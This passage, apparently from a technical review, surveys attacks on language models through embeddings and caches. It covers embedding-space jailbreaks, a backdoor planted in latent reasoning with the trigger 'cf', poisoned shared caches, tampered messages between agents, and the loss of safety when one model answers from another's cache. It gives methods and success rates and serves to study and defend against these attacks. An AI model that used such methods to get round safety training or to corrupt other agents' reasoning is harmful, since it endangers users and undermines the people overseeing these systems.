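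A second experiment shows more clearly how much repetition can add. Other researchers had trained a version of Llama-2 to forget the Harry Potter books. On 55 questions about the books, the original model answered 34.5% correctly and the retrained one 3.6%. The best embedding attack raised the retrained model's score to 25.5%, or 30.9% when Schwinn and colleagues also decoded answers from its intermediate layers. Yet sampling 100 random answers to each question, without any attack, gave 27.8%. Sampling and the attack together reached 38.2%, more than the original model scored in one try. The retrained model clearly still contained the knowledge, but much of the recovery came from asking many times.

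The attack's low computing requirements are better established than its exact success rate. Individual attacks needed nine steps on average to produce a compliant opening, which Schwinn and colleagues report as four orders of magnitude faster than comparable text attacks. They also compared the universal attack with fine-tuning, which removes a model's refusals by changing its weights. Fine-tuning Llama-2 for 50 steps gave a success rate of 88.8%. The embedding attack matched this after 30 steps, used a quarter of the memory, and reached 93.6% after 90 steps.

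### Newer models

Later tests found the same weakness in newer models, though to varying degrees. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 33 open models with at most about 14 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Phi-4. Some had been hardened by training against such vectors. Most of the models answered fewer than 5% of the harmful requests when asked plainly, but embedding attacks often had much higher success rates.

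Beyer and colleagues also ran six text attacks on every model, trying 727 prompts for each request. The text attacks took almost 29 minutes per request on one GPU, and the embedding attack took about 5 seconds. Across model families, the success rates of the two kinds of attack had a linear correlation of 0.87. The vectors match no text, but they seem to exploit weaknesses that text attacks can largely reach too. Beyer and colleagues call the embedding attack impractical in the real world, because most attackers can only send text, but they recommend it as a quick test. However, a set of at least 50 plain requests ranked the models slightly more accurately than the embedding attack did.

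Other work changes the embeddings of the request itself. *Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) starts from word pairs such as "bomb" and "cake" in the same sentence. Using only the words' embeddings, a simple linear classifier could tell 50 words that made Llama-2 refuse from 50 harmless ones with 97.5% accuracy. The paper's method, ETTA, weakens the components of an embedding linked to refusal and tries to leave the rest of its meaning intact, a combination of properties that no word in the vocabulary has.

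ETTA succeeded on 88.6% of requests, averaged over five open models, including Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. The best competing method was about 11 points behind. ETTA's success rate was 77% against a model with extra safety tuning and 60% against a defence that randomly perturbs the input. It also lowered the models' accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test by about 8 points. The largest model in this study had 13 billion parameters, and neither study shows how well such attacks work on much larger ones.

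### How much an attacker can fit into a vector

The target text in these attacks is short, perhaps a dozen tokens, and a single vector can hold far more. Kuratov and colleagues found single vectors from which Llama-3.1-8B could predict up to 1,568 tokens of a novel. Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. In their tests, Llama-3.2-1B could predict 512 tokens from one vector and 7,168 from 16.

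Tarasov and colleagues object that the model often fails to reproduce the text when it has to continue from its own output. This matters less for short targets. They traced the failures almost entirely to mistakes in the first two tokens, and their stricter method avoids these. When they restricted the search to 256 dimensions, the method produced vectors from which Llama-3.1-8B wrote an average of 1,697 tokens without an error.

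In the same study, such a vector seemed to disrupt the model's computation near the start. When Tarasov and colleagues blocked attention to the vector in different layers, only blocking it in the early layers restored the model's abilities. The vector drew between 20% and 60% of all attention in the intermediate layers, but blocking attention to it in the late layers, where it drew the most, made little difference. The attention it attracts later therefore seems to be a symptom of the early disruption rather than the reason the model can do little else while the vector is present.

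### What continuous prompts can and cannot do

Developers also use free vectors for legitimate purposes. In soft prompting, they train a few input vectors so that a model with fixed weights performs a task better. Prefix-tuning does the same at every layer, in effect adding trained entries to the front of the KV cache. The theory of these methods helps show what an attacker could make a model do.

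Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, first showed that a freely chosen vector can make a model produce far more outputs than a token can. If a model always picks its most likely next token and an attacker controls only the first token, the attacker can get at most *V* different outputs, where *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. If the attacker can put any vector in that position instead, a suitably built transformer can produce any of the *V*^*N* possible texts of *N* tokens. With LLaMA-7B, the 32,000 tokens led to 24,426 different continuations, while an incomplete search over vectors found 46,812.

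The special transformer in this proof works like a lookup table: the vector contains the answer, and the weights read it out. Real models learn their weights from text, and there Petrov and colleagues found a limit. Suppose an attacker adds one entry at the front of the cache, with value *v*(0), and a later position gives it a share *a* of its attention. The weights have to add up to one, so the attention to every other position shrinks by the same factor, 1 − *a*. The layer's output becomes

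new output = *a* · *v*(0) + (1 − *a*) · old output

The added entry can shift the output in a fixed direction, but within that layer it cannot change how much the model attends to one word of the text relative to another. Fine-tuning can do so because it changes the weights that produce queries and keys.

Petrov and colleagues tested whether prefix-tuning could make small transformers perform tasks they had and had not learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to sort numbers in ascending order, then tried to make it sort in descending order. Fine-tuning all weights gave 85% accuracy, while prefix-tuning gave 0%. Another model had learned four tasks, including both sorting orders, but nothing in its input indicated which one to perform. A prefix of one vector could select any of the four with at least 90% accuracy. In a larger model, prefixes could also combine two learned skills, sorting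 and adding one, with 93% accuracy. They failed at a new task, counting how often each number appeared. A small change to the weights, with the same number of trained values, reached 92% accuracy on that task.

On this account, continuous prompts mainly bring out skills that a model already has. This limit offers little protection against jailbreaks, since a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may well know how. Petrov and colleagues conclude from the success of adversarial prompts that safety training masks these skills without removing them. Attacks that would have to teach a model something entirely new are less of a concern under this theory.

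That reassurance is incomplete because the strict limit applies only within a single layer. The next layer computes its queries and keys from outputs that the prefix has already shifted, so the attention there can change. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes significantly altered the attention patterns of large models, and that longer prefixes altered them more. This may be compatible with Petrov and colleagues' result, because taking attention away from the text already changes the overall pattern. Their limit also doesn't necessarily cover free input vectors placed after the text, as in Schwinn and colleagues' work, and it doesn't apply to an attacker who can overwrite the cache entries of the text itself.

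Other theoretical work finds that prompts can have greater power, but the proofs rely on specially chosen weights that training may never produce. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that some transformer can approximate any function from a broad class, given a suitable prompt for that function. It also constructs datasets that no prompt of any length can make a given single layer memorise. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) describes a later result that needs only one attention head per layer, though the number of layers has to grow with the length of the input.

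Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, removed this condition. They proved that a one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights can approximate any function from a broad class of continuous ones if it receives the right vectors. Each vector stores one example, an input *x*ᵢ with the desired output *y*ᵢ. Attention then weights the examples by their similarity to the new input *x*:

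output(*x*) = Σ K(*x*, *x*ᵢ) · *y*ᵢ / Σ K(*x*, *x*ᵢ), where K(*x*, *x*ᵢ) = exp( −‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖² / 2*h*² )

The constant *h* sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. Weighting examples this way is an old statistical method called the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, and attention has almost the same form. The network needs no abilities of its own because the prompt supplies all the answers. For the same reason, the method needs many vectors when inputs vary along many dimensions. For smooth functions, halving the error bound takes about 4 times as many vectors if the inputs vary along 2 dimensions, and about 2,000 times as many for 20 dimensions.

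*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with similar results. Free vectors effectively steered both trained and untrained networks by changing their internal states in ways that real tokens could not. The paper also argues that some limits of prompting can only be overcome by changing the weights, but those limits hardly matter to an attacker who wants one forbidden answer.

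### Vectors planted in advance

An attacker can also hide a vector in a model before anyone else uses it. Parekh (2026), in *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, did this with models that reason in hidden states. Before answering, these models take a few latent steps like those described earlier, so a person has no written reasoning to check.

In the THOUGHTSTEER attack, the attacker controls the whole training process, including the data and all the weights, and then publishes a model containing a backdoor. The victim downloads the model and sees its inputs and answers but not its hidden states. Anyone who gets a trigger word into the prompt can then activate the backdoor.

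During training, most examples are normal, and the model learns to answer them correctly. The rest contain a meaningless trigger, "cf", and are paired with a wrong answer. In these examples, an adjustable vector replaces the trigger's embedding. Training adjusts this vector and the model's weights together, with a penalty that keeps the vector close to the original embedding. After training, the attacker writes the vector into the row for "cf" in the model's embedding table. The published model needs no extra code, because looking up "cf" now returns the planted vector. Its effect then spreads through the layers and into each round of hidden reasoning.

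Parekh tested a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 with three such rounds and two Llama 3.2 models with six. The success rate in the table is the share of questions for which a model answered correctly without the trigger and gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer with it.

| Model | Test | Accuracy without trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | ProntoQA (logic) | 99.5% | 100% |
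| GPT-2, 124M | ProsQA (logic) | 98.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | GSM8K | 34.0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | SVAMP | 62.0% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | MultiArith | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | GSM-Hard | 9.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | GSM8K | 50.5% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | SVAMP | 73.0% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | MultiArith | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | GSM-Hard | 11.5% | 99.3% |

The rate was at least 99% in eight of the ten rows. Accuracy without the trigger stayed within 1.5 points of the clean model's, so a benchmark would not have revealed the backdoor. The effect carried over to new kinds of question, since SVAMP, MultiArith and GSM-Hard are arithmetic tests that were not part of the poisoned training. The GSM-Hard figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the models solved only about a tenth of those questions in the first place.

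The learned vector made a large difference. When Parekh tried to plant a similar backdoor in a Llama model by fine-tuning with an ordinary token as the trigger, the best success rate at a usable accuracy was 24.4%. But training also changed the model's weights, so the experiment doesn't show that sending one vector to an unmodified model would divert its reasoning in the same way.

It is also unclear exactly how the reasoning goes wrong. On ProsQA, each individual hidden state still pointed to the correct answer, but the model gave the wrong one every time. Parekh concludes that the backdoor lies in the relation between the states. A weaker version of the attack succeeded only 63% of the time but altered the hidden states on all 200 triggered questions. The model still answered 74 of those questions correctly, so checking answers alone would have missed those cases.

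Unlike the vectors that Schwinn and colleagues found, the planted one can be reached through text, by typing "cf". Testers could therefore find it by accident, but only if they tried the right trigger out of all the words and phrases an attacker might choose.

Further training on clean data often fails to remove the backdoor. After 25 passes over 9,000 clean examples at ordinary learning rates, which set how far each step changes the weights, the backdoor still worked at least 99% of the time. At a higher learning rate of 0.0001, its success rate fell to between 0% and 69%, while accuracy on clean questions stayed at 99% or 100%. The backdoor disappeared only when the training also used strong weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. A user who retrains the model aggressively can therefore remove the backdoor, and one with access to a clean embedding table may be able to spot the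 altered row. Parekh notes that no commercial system uses these reasoning designs yet.

*Embedding Poisoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to tamper with ordinary chat models. The attacker publishes an unaltered model together with hidden code. When a user enters a harmful request that the attacker has prepared for, the code shifts the embeddings of the request's most dangerous words before the model processes them. The weights and the written prompt stay the same, so checking them does not reveal the tampering.

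The attack uses embeddings that lie between those of real tokens. As the researchers gradually shifted the embeddings of a request, Llama-2 first refused, then in some cases gave harmful answers, and finally drifted to other topics or produced gibberish. The useful range was narrow, but a simple gradient-free search could find it. The average success rate on six models was 96.4%. However, the attack only works if the victim runs the attacker's code, and Yuan and colleagues assume that the platforms' security scans miss it. Code with that access could usually do more serious harm in other ways.

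### Who can supply such vectors

The easiest case is a person attacking their own copy of an open-weight model, because they don't need anyone else's system to accept vectors. They might use the results to write malware or run fake accounts. But they could also fine-tune the model, so the embedding attack mainly saves them time and memory. Publishers of models and add-on code can plant vectors for others, as in the two backdoor attacks above. People with access to the connections between agents can alter messages in transit.

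Ordinary customers of most closed models can only send text, but some serving software also lets clients submit embeddings. One example is vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. eSecurity Planet's *Critical vLLM Flaw Puts AI Systems at Risk of Remote Code Execution* explains that the feature is meant for advanced applications that compute the vectors beforehand. If the server runs a public open-weight model, a client can download the same weights and optimise a vector on its own computer. If the operator has privately fine-tuned the model, a vector made for the public version may not work.

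In November 2025, NIST's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail* recorded a different problem with the feature, a flaw in how vLLM loaded embeddings from users. A client could send a sparse tensor, a compact format that lists only the non-zero numbers and their positions. PyTorch, the library that unpacks it, had stopped checking by default whether those positions were valid. A malformed tensor could therefore make the server write data outside the memory set aside for it. This could crash the server and might let the attacker run their own code on it.

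The flaw affected versions from 0.10.2 until the fix in 0.11.1. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* rates it as important because an attacker could reach it over the network without logging in. According to NixOS's *vLLM* advisory, some later versions still had a problem. They turned the missing check on for the whole program while loading a file and then restored the old setting, so if several embeddings arrived at once, one request could turn the check off while another still needed it. Version 0.26.0 fixed this.

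This is a conventional software flaw. The damage happens while the server unpacks the file, before the model computes anything, so the numbers don't need to mean anything to the model. Programmers can specify exactly what a valid file looks like and reject the rest, though their first attempt may miss some cases.

An adversarial vector like those Schwinn and colleagues produced would pass all those checks because it has the right length and number format, every position is valid, and the server loads it correctly. The harm comes from what the model does next, and there is no equivalent rule for which vectors are safe. Updating vLLM therefore does not prevent this second attack. Operators who don't need the feature can avoid both problems by not accepting embeddings from clients.

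## Tampering with messages between agents

Even if a system refuses embeddings from clients, an attacker could alter the messages its own agents send one another in transit. In the main experiments on this, all agents run copies of the same model, so no mapper is involved and the attacker can prepare the alteration on a copy of that model.

### Turning a text attack into a change to the cache

Wang and colleagues tested whether the effect of a malicious prompt could persist without the prompt. They ran the LatentMAS chain of planner, critic, refiner and solver on Qwen3-4B, mainly with arithmetic problems from GSM8K.

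They started with an ordinary text attack. They ran each problem twice, once normally and once with new instructions for one of the first three agents. These told the agent to defend a wrong answer (on GSM8K, always zero) as if it were its own opinion. Wang and colleagues kept the problems that the system solved in the clean run and got wrong in the attacked one. For each of these, they subtracted the clean cache from the attacked cache at the same handoff and layer, which gives a difference δᵢ. The simplest way to combine *n* such differences into one direction *d* is to average them:

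*d* = (1/*n*) Σ δᵢ

In the latent attack, the attacker adds this direction to the cache in a new run with clean prompts:

altered cache = cache + α · *d*

The number α sets the strength. The malicious instructions no longer appear anywhere in the run.

The study also computed directions in two other ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the differences vary most. A training method called RePS uses gradients to find a vector that makes the model more likely to give the wrong answer from the attacked run than the correct one. RePS therefore needs the model's weights and is more like the optimised vectors of the previous section. The table shows the system's accuracy on GSM8K, which was 87.0% without an attack.

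| Agent attacked | Text attack on its instructions | Its outgoing cache plus average difference | Its outgoing cache plus PCA direction | Its outgoing cache plus RePS direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 21.3% | 61.1% | 43.4% | 13.3% |
| Critic | 35.0% | 88.5% | 48.7% | 2.7% |
| Refiner | 26.7% | 37.2% | 49.6% | 19.5% |

The text attacks were already severe. The two directions computed directly from the differences did less damage than the text in every row, and only the trained direction did more. So an attacker who can already rewrite an agent's instructions doesn't need the cache to ruin the answers. More importantly, the latent attack is harder to see. Anyone who reads the prompts after a text attack will find instructions to defend a wrong answer. A latent attack leaves no sign in the prompts, so the only readable trace is a wrong final answer that looks normal.

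The output of an attacked system can look normal. In one example, a problem asks how many grams of crisps a person can eat with 200 calories left for the day, if a 60-gram serving has 250 calories. The clean system correctly answered 48 grams. Under the text attack, it answered zero, based on a made-up rule that only whole servings count. When Wang and colleagues instead added a direction to the planner's hidden states, the system gave the same rule and the same answer. They chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the two attacks produce the same reasoning.

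### Strongest and typical settings

The figures for altered caches come from the most damaging settings that Wang and colleagues found. For each handoff, they first added the direction with a strength of 4 at different layers. They kept the layer where accuracy fell most, tried strengths from 1 to 8 at that layer, and reported the lowest accuracy among the settings that still produced usable answers.

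Among the valid settings that added PCA directions to both keys and values, the most damaging left accuracy at 43.4%, but the median was 81.0%. At least a quarter of these settings had no measurable effect, leaving accuracy at 88.7% or higher. At the critic's handoff, for example, strengths of 1 and 2 had no effect, while a strength of 5 lowered accuracy by 38 points.

In this test, altering the cache's keys, which direct the next agent's attention, did much more damage than altering its values, which carry the content it receives. Averaged over the three handoffs, accuracy under the strongest PCA settings was 65.5% when only the keys were altered, 87.9% when only the values were altered, and 47.2% when both were.

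An attacker with a copy of the system could run the same search in advance, so the strongest settings are relevant to a determined attacker. They don't reliably predict what a hasty or badly informed attacker would achieve.

Wang and colleagues conclude that handoffs are more vulnerable than the hidden states inside an agent, but this depends on the method. It holds for the PCA directions, which had almost no effect on the critic's and refiner's hidden states. RePS cut accuracy to between 19.5% and 29.2% when it altered hidden states.

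### Controls for random damage

To test whether any change of the same size would do as much damage, Wang and colleagues replaced each PCA direction with random numbers of the same overall size, added at the same place and strength. They tried three random draws per setting. When both keys and values were changed, the random draws gave an average accuracy of 87.9% at the planner's handoff and 90.4% at the critic's, compared with 43.4% and 48.7% for the PCA directions. The contrast was weaker at the refiner's handoff, where the random draws averaged 72.3% and varied widely. Directions computed from differences between harmless runs also did little damage, with accuracies between 88.5% and 93.8%. The damage therefore depends on the direction of the change and not only on its size.

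However, ten of the twelve random controls in the main comparison scored higher than the untouched system's baseline of 87.0%, probably because the runs used different questions. The baseline corresponds to 261 correct answers out of 300, but most of the scores for altered caches only make sense if there were 113 questions. If the questions did differ, the true drops may be somewhat larger than the published ones, and the comparison with the text attacks is approximate.

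The study also checked that the answers were not broken. On GSM8K, a setting counted only if at most 2% of answers lacked a final number and at most 2% showed signs of collapse, such as an empty response or long rows of underscores. Fluent nonsense that ended in a number would still pass. The limits were looser on HumanEval+, a programming test, where up to 55% of answers could lack usable code. Accuracy there fell from 60.4% to zero in the worst case, but this is weaker evidence of a hidden attack because many outputs may have been visibly defective.

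Wang and colleagues also argue that the PCA directions reproduce the failures of the text attack, but the overlap is modest. At the planner's handoff, 76 of the 92 problems that the direction broke had also failed under the text attack, compared with about 61 expected by chance. At the other two handoffs, the overlap was about 1.2 times the chance level. The directions clearly make the system fail, but there is only limited evidence that they reproduce the specific errors that the text caused.

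### New questions and other models

Wang and colleagues next ran a test on 113 GSM8K questions that they had not used to compute the directions. With the same directions and settings as before, the altered caches kept 92.0% of their effect, so an attacker could compute a direction once and use it on problems they have never seen. Wang and colleagues state that they did not tune the settings on these questions. It would help to know whether the earlier tests used different questions, since those figures also seem to come from sets of 113.

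Some directions also worked on other tasks. The direction from the planner's GSM8K handoff lowered accuracy on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, from 91.0% to 41.6%. Directions from HumanEval+ transferred much less well.

The attack was weaker on a larger model. With Qwen3-8B, PCA directions lowered GSM8K accuracy from 88.3% to between 61.1% and 81.4%, depending on which handoff was attacked. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 80.5% to between 54.9% and 75.2%. In a variant where the agents exchanged averaged embeddings instead of caches, accuracy fell by 29 points when one handoff was attacked and by 3 and 7 points for the other two. No model in the study had more than 8 billion parameters.

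### A plausible statement with a corrupted cache

Brito and Baquero's design, mentioned earlier, is one possible safeguard. Specialist agents send a short readable statement, called a commitment, along with each cache. The evidence for each question is split among about four specialists on average, and none of them has all of it. Before the coordinator answers, the verifier can exclude specialists based on their commitments.

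Without an attack, the caches seemed to help. On 65 questions from HiddenBench, a test of reasoning with divided evidence, Qwen3-4B matched the reference answer exactly 33.8% of the time with caches and 23.1% with commitments alone. That gain of 10.8 points could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.5 to +23.1). The evidence is stronger for Qwen3-8B, whose score rose from 26.2% to 41.5%. On 7,405 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several documents, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 24.4% to 45.0%. But the text version received only short statements, so longer written reports might have closed part of the gap.

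The study distinguishes three levels of access for an attacker who has taken over a specialist:

- **Text only.** The attacker controls what the specialist writes and can make it lie.
- **Write access to the cache.** The attacker can also overwrite part of the specialist's cache, but cannot compute gradients.
- **White-box access.** The attacker can also compute gradients through the coordinator and optimise the altered cache.

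In the main attack tests, one specialist per question was malicious. The attack changed only the cache entries from that specialist's five latent steps and left those for its written prompt intact. The clean system answered 21 of the 65 questions correctly in these runs.

| What the attacker did | Exact match | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.3% | – |
| Told the specialist to argue for a wrong answer | 23.1% | 9 of 21 |
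| Replaced the latent-step entries with random numbers | 0% | 21 of 21 |
| Multiplied these entries by 8 | 0% | 21 of 21 |
| Reversed their sign | 35.4% | 2 of 21 |

Corrupting a few positions from one agent left no correct answers, even though the other specialists' caches were intact. Multiplying the entries by 8 also reduced exact match to zero with Qwen3-8B and on HotPotQA. Random numbers were a less reliable attack, and with Qwen3-8B they lowered exact match on HiddenBench only from 41.5% to 20.0%.

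The damage seems to come from abnormally large numbers. When Brito and Baquero scaled the random numbers to the size of entries in honest messages, the exact-match score was 35.4%, about the same as without an attack. A filter on message magnitude can therefore catch unscaled random numbers, although a white-box attacker can get past it.

Crude corruption sabotages the answer but does not let the attacker choose it. It may also be easy to notice. In the two attacks that reduced exact match to zero, the answers shared almost no words with the reference answers, which suggests that many were broken. The lying specialist did less damage overall, and the drop could be due to chance, but the coordinator gave the attacker's chosen answer to 27 of the 65 questions.

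The commitments offered little protection. Even when judging text, the verifier rejected honest specialists (89 of 188) almost as often as lying ones (33 of 65). When the attacker had corrupted only the cache, filtering by commitment raised exact match only to about 15%, less than half the level without an attack. Some of that recovery may be due to chance, since a verifier that rejects about half of the specialists will sometimes remove the malicious one.

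A better verifier would detect more lies but would still miss a corrupted cache. To be useful as a check, the commitment has to be tied to the cache. A signed manifest covering both can do this, but it only detects changes made after the specialist sent the commitment and cache.

### How an attacker could get write access

Both studies gave the attacker write access from the start. How realistic this is depends on who runs the agents. If an operator accepts caches from agents run by other organisations, every sender has write access to its own messages without breaking into anything. Such systems are still rare. Where one operator runs all the agents, an outsider first has to compromise part of the system.

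Altering the cache makes more sense for an attacker who has compromised only a component that stores or transports caches, such as the network link between prefill and decode machines, because that component may have no access to the written prompt or the answer. An attacker who controls the whole server could change the prompts or the final answer directly, or replace the model, so altering the cache would mainly help them avoid leaving traces in the text logs.

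Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, assumed this kind of access. Their attack, history swapping, overwrites part of a cache while the model is writing its answer. They asked four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters about making espresso, then replaced the most recent part of the cache with entries from a text about the life of a star. The answer changed topic in 64 of 324 settings. All 64 were among the 108 settings that overwrote every layer, so the attack worked in about 59% of those. Overwriting a quarter of the layers never changed the topic.

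The results were hard to control. With Qwen3-8B, replacing 75% of the cache switched the answer to stars immediately. Replacing 50% made the model repeat itself until it reached the length limit, and replacing 25% changed the topic only after a delay. Even after a switch, the model often ended with the espresso table it had apparently planned earlier. Ganesh and colleagues tested only one pair of topics, and a user who asked about coffee would notice an answer about supernovae.

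The least an attacker can change is a single bit. In a hardware attack called Rowhammer, the attacker reads certain rows of memory so often that a bit in a neighbouring row flips, even if the attacker has no right to change it. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, studied what such a flip could do to a cache in vLLM. When many requests begin with the same system prompt, vLLM keeps one copy of the prompt's cache, and nothing checks whether that copy has changed. A flipped bit in it can therefore affect every later request that uses the prompt.

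The attacker has to share a graphics card with the victim, and the card must have a vulnerable type of memory, no hardware separation between customers and error correction turned off. Some cloud providers offer such cards. Yamamoto and Matsuura simulated the flips in software, using Qwen3-8B. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, a flip changed the wording of 64% of the previously correct responses but made only 3.8% of them wrong. Merely processing the requests in different batches made 1.5% wrong. On TriviaQA, flips made about 0.3% wrong. Most of the wrong answers looked like ordinary mistakes, which makes the fault hard to notice, but the attacker can't choose which answers go wrong or how.

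### Poisoning a shared cache without write access

Ordinary users can sometimes influence a cache that the server later reuses for someone else, depending on how the server matches stored caches to new requests. Standard prefix caching reuses a cache only when the new prompt has an identical opening, so the stored cache matches what the model would compute for the new prompt, and an attacker gains no influence.

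This rule limits reuse, because a popular document often appears after different text. Some newer systems therefore store caches for chunks of text and reuse a chunk's cache wherever the same tokens appear. *HijackKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) exploits the fact that a chunk's keys and values also depend on the text before it. Suppose many employees ask a chatbot about the same company FAQ. The attacker submits a piece of optimised text followed by a passage from the FAQ. The model computes the passage's cache while attending to the attacker's text, and the server stores it. When a colleague later asks about the FAQ in a prompt that contains nothing malicious, the server matches the passage and reuses the poisoned cache.

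In tests on three models with about 8 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 94%. Judging by their detailed results, this counts any change in the answer. The model gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer about 90% of the time on average. By default, the poisoned passage made up 30% of the user's context, and in most runs the server recomputed a tenth of the reused entries. The attacker's text was only 32 tokens long, but it had to be optimised. In a separate comparison, random text of that length never produced the chosen answer, and a plain instruction produced it 17.5% of the time.

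These figures assume that the attacker has a copy of the target model to optimise on. When Zhang and colleagues optimised the text on Llama-3.1-8B and used it against other models, the attacker's chosen answer appeared only 9% to 46% of the time, and about 37% of the time on the largest, Llama-3.3-70B. But the answer changed in some way 62% to 97% of the time, so an attacker who only wants to cause errors needs to know less about the target model.

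The server also has to share caches between users and match chunks regardless of their position. Zhang and colleagues name LMCache as a commercial platform that offers position-independent reuse. Even on such a server, the attack fails if there is already an unpoisoned cache for the passage, or if the server deletes the poisoned one before anyone uses it. The main experiments assume that neither happens. Very popular passages are probably already cached and obscure ones are rarely reused, so the attack is most practical for moderately popular passages.

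Zhang and colleagues call prefix caching secure, which is true as long as the server matches prompts correctly. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (Zhu, Jung and Szyller, 2026) cites other research in which attackers made different prompts share a lookup key, so the server confused them. Developers can fix this matching flaw without giving up prefix caching.

Zhu and colleagues' attack targets systems that store a model's past reasoning to help with later questions. Using only the chat interface, the attacker leads the model to write one response that argues for a wrong answer, then a second that states this answer without the argument. The system stores only the second response and its cache. Because the model computed this cache while attending to the first response, the cache retains some of the misleading argument's influence.

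In tests on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker got the intended wrong answer or faulty program in 40% to 79% of cases when a later user asked exactly the same question. To see how much of this was due to the deleted response, Zhu and colleagues also computed a cache from the second response alone. This cache was less effective for every model and test, even though the visible text was the same.

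A detector for prompt injections flagged only 1% of the stored responses, which contain no instructions for it to detect. They do contain the attacker's wrong answer, so a check for factual errors or faulty code might catch some of them.

When the system instead searched its store for entries related to a new question, the attack succeeded in 16% to 46% of cases. It worked best on simple programming tasks with a common goal. The store held only entries the researchers had built for the attack, so every search returned poisoned ones. The success rate would probably be lower in a store with many unpoisoned entries.

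## When one model answers from what another has read

The attacks in the previous section involved altering a cache, or getting a server to reuse one that the attacker's text had influenced. A handoff between agents running different models can weaken safety without either. Baser and colleagues sent ordinary text through such handoffs and compared the target model's answers with those it gave after reading the same text itself. After the handoff, the target often complied with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused, or followed planted instructions it would otherwise have ignored. The researchers' explanation is that much of a model's safety training works through how the model reads a prompt, and in a handoff a different model reads the prompt.

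### A subagent that reads a web page

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to fix a bug, and the bug report links to a web page where a stranger has planted an instruction. The assistant's main agent is a large model that its developers have hardened against prompt injection because it constantly handles untrusted files and pages. To save money, it delegates the reading to a smaller subagent. Coding assistants already do this, but their subagents return summaries as text, so the main agent at least reads the summary itself.

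With vector messages, the subagent fetches and reads the page, a mapper converts the subagent's KV cache, and the main agent writes the patch from the result. The main agent's developers trained it to treat an instruction in a web page differently from one given by the user, but that training takes effect while the model reads. Here only the subagent reads the page, and it may not have had such training.

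Reading and answering are also split between models when a small model passes a hard request to a larger one, when a user switches models during a conversation, or when an operator runs prefill on a cheaper model. In these cases, the dangerous text may be the user's own request. The tests described here did not include *Cache-to-Cache*, whose target model still reads the text itself.

### How the tests worked

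Baser and colleagues, who call their framework CHASM, tested three pairs of open-weight models. In the main tests, a smaller source model passed its cache to a larger target from the same family. For each pair they used four types of mapper: the ridge mapper, its neural-network variant, CacheBridge and SwaT. They fitted each mapper once on FineWeb-Edu, the educational web text that is the published default, and once on UltraChat, a dataset of chat conversations, for a total of 24 settings.

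The baseline in each test was the answer the target gave when it read the full prompt itself. In the handoff, the source read everything except the last token, the mapper converted the source's cache, and the target processed only that last token before it began to answer. The prompt format and decoding settings were the same in both cases, so any systematic difference comes from the cache.

The main test set was 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark with a classifier that judges whether an answer complies with the request. Another 313 requests came from a second benchmark, StrongREJECT. A second AI judge agreed with the classifier on 91% of answers, but nobody checked a sample of the transferred answers by hand.

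The study used McNemar's test to decide whether a change was significant. The test considers only the requests where the two verdicts differ. If the handoff had no effect, about as many requests should flip from refusal to compliance as from compliance to refusal. Comparing the same requests also helps to separate the effect from noise, since a different batch size alone changed 2% to 3% of the verdicts.

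The table gives HarmBench success rates for each target alone and the percentage-point changes across its eight mappers. The template column uses a subset of 159 requests, and its baseline is each template's own success rate on the target.

| Source → target | Target alone | No attack | Largest gain with a jailbreak template | Largest gain from switching | Source without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
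| Qwen3 14B → 32B | 18.8% | −7.5 to +12.5 | +57.2 | +20.8 | +33.3 to +42.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B → Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | −15.8 to +16.7 | +69.2 | +29.2 | +16.3 to +40.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B → 14B | 25.0% | +2.5 to +24.6 | +52.8 | +38.8 | +23.8 to +45.4 |

### Harmful requests without an attack

In the simplest test, the only attacker was a user who made a harmful request without any tricks, and the source was a normal safety-trained model. The rate of harmful answers still rose significantly in 13 of the 24 settings. Ministral had the largest increase, from 25.0% to 49.6%, with SwaT fitted on chat.

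In seven of these 13 settings, the rate was also significantly higher than the source's own, meaning that the two models together refused less often than either did alone. Weaker refusals inherited by the target from the smaller source would not fully explain these seven results.

On Llama, four of the eight mappers instead made the target significantly safer, by up to 15.8 points. The target still refused only 4.8% to 7.2% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 6.8% without a handoff, so it hadn't started refusing everything. Only two of the four improvements persisted when the model sampled its answers instead of always choosing the most likely token. The type of mapper doesn't predict whether the target becomes more or less safe. The ridge mapper fitted on web text produced the 15.8-point improvement on Llama but made Ministral less safe by 10.0 points.

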